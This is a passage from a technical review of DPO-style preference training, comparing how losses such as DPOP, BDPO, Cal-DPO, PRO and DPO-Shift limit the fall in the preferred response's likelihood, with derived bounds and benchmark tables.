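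These are correlations across training runs, and a run with a smaller $\beta$ differs from the others in more than its likelihoods. The 7B model, the reward model and the prompts are also private, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

Shi and colleagues looked for signs that a fall in likelihood has gone too far. They measured the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly among them. With DPO and IPO, this entropy rose at first and later fell, often starting to fall when win probability did. Large gaps between the likelihoods of preferred and dispreferred responses coincided with falling win probability, especially after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the epoch on UltraFeedback. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the ten most likely tokens together lost probability to the rest of the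 vocabulary. The answers then became more random, which can lead a model to mix languages.

The rise and fall in entropy may reconcile two seemingly conflicting accounts. Won and colleagues describe preference training as smoothing the reference model, while Ren and Sutherland describe it as concentrating probability on the most likely tokens. Smoothing would raise entropy and concentration would lower it, so each may dominate at a different stage of the same run. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* also describes a gradual shift of probability as one suspected cause of the decline in quality during training.

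Later experiments give some support for keeping the preferred response's likelihood from falling. N-DPO, which held it roughly constant, gave better win rates than DPO on all three models that Im and colleagues tested. Mouiche and Bahi weakened the downward push on dispreferred responses that were already unlikely, and preferred responses then gained 1.2 to 1.3 nats instead of losing likelihood. They report that judges favoured the answers of models trained this way across 32 comparisons of several models and losses. But in the Pythia-410M runs, unrelated responses also lost only 1.4 to 3.9 nats with the change, compared with 27.55 without it. The answers may therefore have improved because the change protected the rest of the model's output, and the preferred response's higher likelihood may only be a sign of that.

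## Which changes to the objective protect the preferred response?

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses, so it does not by itself preserve the likelihood of preferred responses. Developers can address this by adding a term to the loss or rebalancing its gradient. χPO and SquaredPO instead replace the KL divergence used to derive the loss, and Razin and colleagues filter the data without changing the loss. Most changes to the objective discourage a fall in the preferred likelihood, but only some limit how far it can fall.

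A training run normally ends with a lower average loss than it started with. So if a large enough fall in the preferred log-likelihood would push a modified loss above its starting value, the average fall is limited in any run that lowers the average loss. Plain DPO has no such limit, because its loss can be close to zero however far both likelihoods have fallen.

### An added likelihood term

One common change adds the SFT loss on the preferred response, called the NLL (negative log-likelihood) term, with a weight $\alpha$:

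$$\log(1+e^{-\beta M})-\alpha\log\pi(y_w\mid x).$$

At the start, this loss equals $\log 2-\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$. If the average loss over the training pairs is no higher than it was then, subtracting the starting value gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-\beta M})\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_w]\le\log 2
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\mathbb{E}[\Delta_w]\ge-\frac{\log 2}{\alpha}.$$

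The last step requires only that the DPO part is never negative, so the floor holds for any model, optimiser and $\beta$. The floor applies to the average over the training pairs, so the likelihood of one preferred response can fall much further if others offset the drop. It does not apply to held-out pairs.

Some developers divide the NLL term by the response's length. The same argument then limits the average fall *per token* to $(\log 2)/\alpha$, which is a much weaker guarantee for a long response:

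| α | Largest average fall, whole-response NLL (nats) | Largest average fall, length-normalised NLL, 200-token responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 13,863 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1,386 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 139 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 14 |

The floor on the preferred response's log-probability also depends on how far the margin loss can drop. IPO with a target of 10 nats starts at a loss of 100, so adding a whole-response NLL term with $\alpha=1$ guarantees only that this log-probability falls by at most 100 nats on average.

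*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes $\alpha=1$ with $\beta=0.1$ as a common choice. At the start of training, the NLL term then pushes the preferred response up 20 times as strongly as the DPO term, and once the margin reaches 30 nats, more than 200 times as strongly. The floor is tight at this setting because most of the training is SFT on the preferred responses.

The paper plots the loss for different values of $\alpha$, using a pair whose preferred and dispreferred responses have reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ at 0.01 or 0.1, the plot looks much like DPO's. We would expect this from the floor, since $\alpha=0.1$ still allows the preferred probability to fall from 0.4 to 0.0004. With $\alpha=10$, the NLL term dominates.

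They also trained Qwen 0.5B for 100 epochs on one per cent of UltraFeedback. With DPO, the likelihoods of both the preferred and dispreferred responses fell. With $\alpha=1$, the probability of the preferred responses approached one and that of the dispreferred responses approached zero. But the model still moved almost as far from the reference as it did with DPO, with a KL divergence of 347 compared with 372. When asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, it produced a long string of meaningless fractions. Developers normally train for far fewer than 100 epochs, so this result shows what the objective allows in an extreme case.

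### A penalty that a larger margin can offset

Pal and colleagues proposed DPOP in *Smaug* to stop the preferred likelihood from dropping below its reference value. The loss subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[M-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_w)\big]\Big).$$

When $\Delta_w$ is negative, the expression in square brackets equals $(1+\lambda)\Delta_w-\Delta_l$. With $\lambda=5$, the value Pal and colleagues use, a one-nat drop in the preferred response's log-probability cancels the benefit of a six-nat drop in the dispreferred response's.

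This penalises a fall in the preferred response's likelihood but doesn't limit it, because the dispreferred response's likelihood can always fall far enough to offset the penalty. Suppose $\Delta_w=-2$ and $\Delta_l=-20$. The expression in brackets is 8, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss is 0.37, well below the initial 0.69. With changes of −50 and −320 nats, the loss is only 0.13.

DPOP works better in practice than this suggests because it changes the relative weights of the two gradients. They have equal weight, as in DPO, while the preferred response is above its reference likelihood, but when it falls below, the preferred gradient has six times the weight of the dispreferred one. By the gradient condition derived earlier, a small step on one pair then raises the preferred response's likelihood unless the dispreferred gradient is more than six times as large as the preferred one. We therefore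 expect this likelihood to stay near its reference value if DPO alone would have lowered it.

Cho and colleagues tested DPOP on a small network that chose among four responses to each of four prompts. DPOP kept the preferred responses from losing probability but did not make them meaningfully more likely. The probability of the dispreferred responses fell towards zero, and some responses outside the training pairs became more likely. In the longer training run with Qwen 0.5B, DPOP did raise the likelihood of the preferred responses.

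### Limiting the reward for pushing the dispreferred response down

DPO can always lower its loss by making the dispreferred response less likely. Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method that Cho and colleagues propose, removes most of this incentive. It replaces $\pi(y_l)$ in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference probabilities, $\lambda\pi(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, where $\lambda$ lies between zero and one. Written with log-ratios, the loss is

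$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w-\log(\lambda e^{\Delta_l}+1-\lambda)\big]\Big).$$

If the loss on a pair is no higher than at the start, the expression in square brackets is at least zero. Hence

$$\Delta_w\ \ge\ \log(\lambda e^{\Delta_l}+1-\lambda)\ \ge\ \log(1-\lambda).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the preferred response keeps at least half its reference probability, so its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69 nats. A whole-response NLL term with $\alpha=1$ gives the same floor.

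Cho and colleagues prove the lower bound for a single pair whose loss falls at every step, but the bound depends only on the final loss and extends to a whole dataset. Since the logistic loss is convex in the bracketed expression, an average loss of at most $\log 2$ implies that the expression averages at least zero. The average $\Delta_w$ is therefore at least $\log(1-\lambda)$.

BDPO can also guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely than it was under the reference. With $\lambda=0.5$, the dispreferred response can contribute at most 0.69 nats to the bracketed expression, so anything above that must come from the preferred response. If $\beta=0.1$ as well, the guarantee holds whenever the loss is below 0.659.

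Cho and colleagues attribute BDPO's stability to its derivative with respect to $\pi(y_l)$, which stays finite as that probability approaches zero, while DPO's goes to infinity. But DPO's gradient with respect to the model's parameters stays finite too, as we saw with Yan and colleagues' argument. The relative weight of the preferred and dispreferred gradients matters more. With $\lambda=0.5$, BDPO starts by giving the preferred gradient twice the weight of the dispreferred one, and this rises to about 21 times once the dispreferred response has lost 3 nats of log-probability. From then on, BDPO mostly trains on the preferred response, with a weight that never exceeds $\beta$.

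The table compares the four methods on KL values from the 100-epoch run and benchmark scores from separate runs of one to three epochs. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Method | KL from reference | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 372 | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with NLL term, α = 1 | 347 | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
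| DPOP, λ = 5 | 240 | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 177 | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO was best on every measure, but the benchmark differences are small. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration once and reported the best combination of learning rate and training length for each method. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the standard error of a score near 28 per cent is about 1.2 points. Training with the NLL term, which gives the same floor as BDPO, produced a lower GSM8K score than plain DPO.

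### Constraints on the pair

Another approach is to restrict how the two probabilities can move together. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, the first version of their *C2-DPO* paper, choose a function $\varphi$ that always rises or always falls, and require

$$\varphi(\pi(y_w))+\varphi(\pi(y_l))=\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w))+\varphi(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)).$$

The two probabilities then cannot both rise or both fall. If the margin is positive, the preferred response must be the one that rises.

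Taking $\varphi$ to be the logarithm gives $\Delta_w+\Delta_l=0, so the preferred response's log-probability rises by exactly half the margin and the dispreferred response's falls by the same amount. Enforcing this constraint exactly would be too strict, because if both responses are drawn independently from the reference, the average of $\Delta_w+\Delta_l$ over fresh pairs is $-2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is zero only if the model has not changed.

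The other choice that Asadi and colleagues test, $\varphi(z)=z$, keeps the pair's total probability constant, so the preferred response can gain only the probability that the dispreferred one loses. How much this can raise the preferred response's log-likelihood depends on which response was more likely at the start. If the preferred response has a reference log-likelihood of −100 and the dispreferred one −120, the preferred response can gain at most about two billionths of a nat. If the two values are swapped, it can gain up to 20 nats.

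In practice, a penalty for breaking the constraint is added to the loss. For the logarithmic constraint, one such penalty is $\lambda(\Delta_w+\Delta_l)^2$, with $\lambda=2\times10^{-4}$. If the average loss is no higher than at the start and $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response's log-likelihood can fall by at most about 17 nats on average. At that limit, the margin is about 14.5 nats, the DPO part of the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.21, and the penalty equals that drop of 0.48.

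Zephyr-7B-SFT was trained on UltraFeedback, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the results with those of DPO. The versions based on the logarithm did better than those based on raw probabilities. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, the logarithmic versions were also competitive with other methods meant to keep the preferred likelihood from falling, including DPOP. On the Reddit summaries, the improvement over DPO appeared at higher sampling temperatures.

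### Targets for each response

Cal-DPO gives each response its own target instead of constraining the pair. As Asadi and colleagues describe it, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(M)+\big(\beta\Delta_w-\tfrac12\big)^2+\big(\beta\Delta_l+\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

The targets stand in for the true rewards, which are unknown. With $\beta=0.1$, the squared terms are lowest when the preferred response has gained 5 nats and the dispreferred one has lost 5. SPPO has nearly the same squared terms but leaves out the DPO term.

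The loss starts at 1.19, and in any run that ends no higher, the log-likelihood of the preferred responses falls by at most about 5 nats on average. A much larger weight on the squared terms would lower this limit to about 2 nats. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M runs, Cal-DPO raised the preferred likelihood, whereas DPO lowered it, but Cal-DPO's average margin was about half of DPO's.

Fixed targets do not depend on how good the responses are, so the better of two poor responses has the same target as an excellent preferred response, even though optimising the RLHF objective would often make the poor one less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed Anchored Preference Optimization in 2024 as another way to address underspecification. According to Asadi and colleagues, it offers finer control over the two implicit rewards.

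### Comparison with the untrained responses

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) supplies the missing comparison between the training pair and all other responses. Guo and colleagues begin by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. For a single pair, the split is

$$\log(1+e^{-\beta M})=\log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\sigma(\beta M)\big),$$

where the last term is the KL divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads with probability $\sigma(\beta M)$.

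The middle term pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down with constant strength. The KL term is the same whichever response was preferred, and it grows as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. When the loss covers every possible pair of responses, the KL terms tie each log-ratio to all the others. In ordinary DPO, they cover only the training pairs, so both log-ratios can shift together without changing the loss. Guo and colleagues conclude that this simplified regulariser causes the underdetermination.

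Restoring the full regulariser would require a sum over every possible response. PRO avoids this by treating all responses outside the training data as a single "hyper response" $H$. Its probability is one minus the total probability of the training responses, so computing it requires no extra samples. For preference pairs, one version of PRO is equivalent to DPO with added comparisons between each training response and $H$, all labelled as ties. With one pair per prompt, the loss is proportional, up to a constant, to

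$$\log(1+e^{-\beta M})+\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}2\log\cosh\frac{\beta\,(\Delta(y)-\Delta_H)}{2}.$$

Here $\eta$, between zero and one, sets how much weight the training responses get compared with $H$, and $\Delta_H$ is the log-ratio of $H$.

In the earlier three-response example, Policies A and B had the same DPO loss, but Policy B moved most of the probability to the third response, which is now $H$. With $\eta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.05 below its starting value under Policy A and 0.03 above it under Policy B.

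When each prompt has one preference pair, we can show that the optimal policy always makes the preferred response more likely than it was under the reference model. Guo and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the ratio of a response's probability to its reference probability is the same value $C$ for every response outside the pair, above $C$ for the preferred response and below $C$ for the dispreferred one. If $C$ is at least one, the preferred response has gained probability. If $C$ is less than one, every other response has lost probability, so the preferred response must have gained it. This assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that an optimum exists, which requires a strong enough regulariser.

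When the responses are long, $H$ has almost all the probability before and after training, so $\Delta_H$ is nearly zero and the extra terms just pull each log-ratio towards zero. With the same $\eta$ and $\beta$, the loss is lowest when the preferred response has gained 5.3 nats and the dispreferred one has lost 5.3. These values are close to Cal-DPO's targets, though the derivations are very different. If the loss ends no higher than it started, the log-probability of preferred responses has fallen by at most 3.7 nats on average.

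Guo and colleagues report that PRO raised the probability of preferred responses during training. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, PRO scored 20.2 per cent on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 18.4 for DPO. On IFEval, PRO scored 29.0 and DPO 19.2. DPO did slightly better on the science questions in ARC. Each figure is the best over several values of $\beta$.

In experiments with Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic-HH, DPO's responses became much longer during training and their win rate fell, while both measures stayed steady with PRO. KTO scores each response separately and so does not share DPO's underdetermination, but its average response length also doubled, from 114 to 236, and its win rate fell. Determining the level of each likelihood is therefore not enough by itself to prevent longer responses and a lower win rate.

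### Changing the balance between the two gradients

DPO-Shift, the method of Yang and colleagues, multiplies the dispreferred log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below one:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_w-f\,\Delta_l]\big).$$

The gradient of the preferred response then has $1/f$ times the weight of the dispreferred one. DPOP weights the gradients similarly once the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model, with $f=1/6$ and a larger $\beta$.

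This objective also sets no lower limit on the preferred response's likelihood. The loss stays below its starting value as long as the preferred response's log-likelihood falls by less than $f$ times as much as the dispreferred one's. The factor $f$ also means that raising both log-likelihoods equally lowers the loss, but only weakly. With $f=0.95$, raising both by 20 nats has the same effect as widening the margin by one nat.

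This protection usually makes the margin smaller. Compared with DPO, one training step changes the preferred log-likelihood by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, and changes a smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$. Yang and colleagues measured both quantities on UltraFeedback test pairs with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The first was positive for 71.4 per cent of pairs, and the second was negative for 81.7 per cent.

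The running example, with squared gradient norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, shows the trade-off. The entries are changes in log-likelihood for one small step, in multiples of $C$:

| $f$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1.00 | −4.00 | +3.00 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 | −3.55 | +2.80 |
| 0.7 | +0.50 | −1.30 | +1.80 |
| 0.5 | +1.50 | +0.50 | +1.00 |

A value of $f$ near one preserves most of the margin but may not stop the preferred response from becoming less likely, while a value that is too low makes the dispreferred response more likely as well. Values above one are dangerous because lowering both likelihoods then reduces the loss. When Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with $f=1.05$, the model soon produced unreadable text.

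Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, set the balance from the gradients themselves. Let $r$ be the weight of the preferred gradient divided by that of the dispreferred one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between them. When $\rho$ is positive, their condition for a small step to raise the preferred response (or leave it unchanged) without raising the dispreferred one is

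$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}\ \le\ r\ \le\ \frac1\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}.$$

The paper calls this range the "disentanglement band". Lying within it is equivalent to satisfying the two gradient inequalities from earlier. In the running example, the band extends from 1.25 to 1.8, so DPO, which always has $r=1$, falls below it.

Their contribution is to aim for the middle of the band. "Reward calibration" rescales the gradients of an existing loss so that $r=\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, or 1.5 in the example, without changing the loss value. A step then moves the parameters along

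$$\frac{g_w}{\|g_w\|}-\frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}.$$

To first order, this changes the two log-likelihoods in proportion to $\|g_w\|(1-\rho)$ and $-\|g_l\|(1-\rho)$, so the preferred response becomes more likely and the dispreferred one less likely unless their gradients point in exactly the same direction.

The guarantee applies to a small plain-gradient step on one pair. Chen and colleagues estimate the norms from the output layer or the last trainable layers and smooth the ratios over many steps, so individual pairs can still fall outside the band. Other pairs and the optimiser can also change the direction. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, calibrated runs followed the desired pattern more often, usually after an early transition.

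The large gains reported for calibration with Mistral-7B should be interpreted cautiously. Calibration raised the average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 for DPO and from 16.5 to 36.3 for DDRO, a loss that treats each response separately. But the uncalibrated DDRO model scored zero on both maths tests, and the uncalibrated DPO model scored exactly the same as it did on three of the other benchmarks. This suggests that something went wrong in both runs or in their evaluation. With Qwen2.5-7B, where DPO worked normally, calibration raised the average by only 0.48 points.

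Mouiche and Bahi's Gradient-Gated DPO also changes the balance during training, by pushing down the likelihood of dispreferred responses less strongly when they are already unlikely. BDPO's mixture has a similar effect.

### How much protection each loss gives

The table shows how much each loss has changed since the start of training in two cases, both with a margin of 10 nats and $\beta=0.1$. In the first case, only the dispreferred response has lost likelihood. In the second, both responses have lost 10 nats more than in the first. The losses have different scales, so the signs of the changes matter more than their sizes.

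| Loss and setting | Largest average preferred fall (nats) | Loss change, (0, −10) | Loss change, (−10, −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Whole-response NLL term, α = 1 | 0.69 | −0.38 | +9.62 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.03 | +0.57 |
| PRO, η = 0.5, long responses | 3.7 | −0.14 | +0.73 |
| Cal-DPO | 5.2 | −0.69 | +3.31 |
| C2-DPO, squared log penalty, λ = 0.0002 | 17 | −0.36 | −0.20 |
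| DPOP, λ = 5 | No limit | −0.38 | +3.33 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | No limit | −0.37 | −0.35 |

DPOP penalises the joint fall heavily at this margin, but its loss would drop back below the starting value once the dispreferred response's log-likelihood had fallen by more than 60 nats. C2-DPO's penalty is so light that the joint fall still lowers the loss. DPO-Shift is almost indistinguishable from DPO in both cases, so any protection it gives must come from the effect of its gradients over many steps.

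Each of these changes except Cal-DPO adds at least one setting for the developer to choose. Reward calibration adds a smoothing rate, but its value seems to matter little. When Chen and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 0.999 with Pythia-2.8B, average benchmark scores stayed between 28.4 and 29.0.

Protecting the likelihood of preferred responses often did not improve the model. Held-out preferred responses were much more likely after DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$ than after DPO. On MT-Bench, however, the same setting scored 6.44 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 6.51 for DPO, and tied with DPO on Qwen 2 7B. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on each model, including some that varied $f$ during training. Of the 32 results, 21 were below DPO's score, 10 were above it and one was equal. The lowest values of $f$, which protect the preferred likelihood most, scored worst.

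In another comparison, DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO when $f$ was close to one. The judge was given the dataset's preferred response and considered how close each answer came to it. This criterion favours methods that keep the preferred response likely, so the comparison is weaker evidence of general quality than MT-Bench.

The NLL term also has a mixed record. It improved accuracy in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment but made the model worse in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* and in Cho and colleagues' GSM8K test. Asadi and colleagues found that raising the preferred response's probability did not always give the best final model. They suggest that the best results usually come from making some unseen answers more likely. A strict floor on the preferred response's likelihood can make that harder when the response is mediocre, because it preserves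 the likelihood of an answer that the model could improve on.
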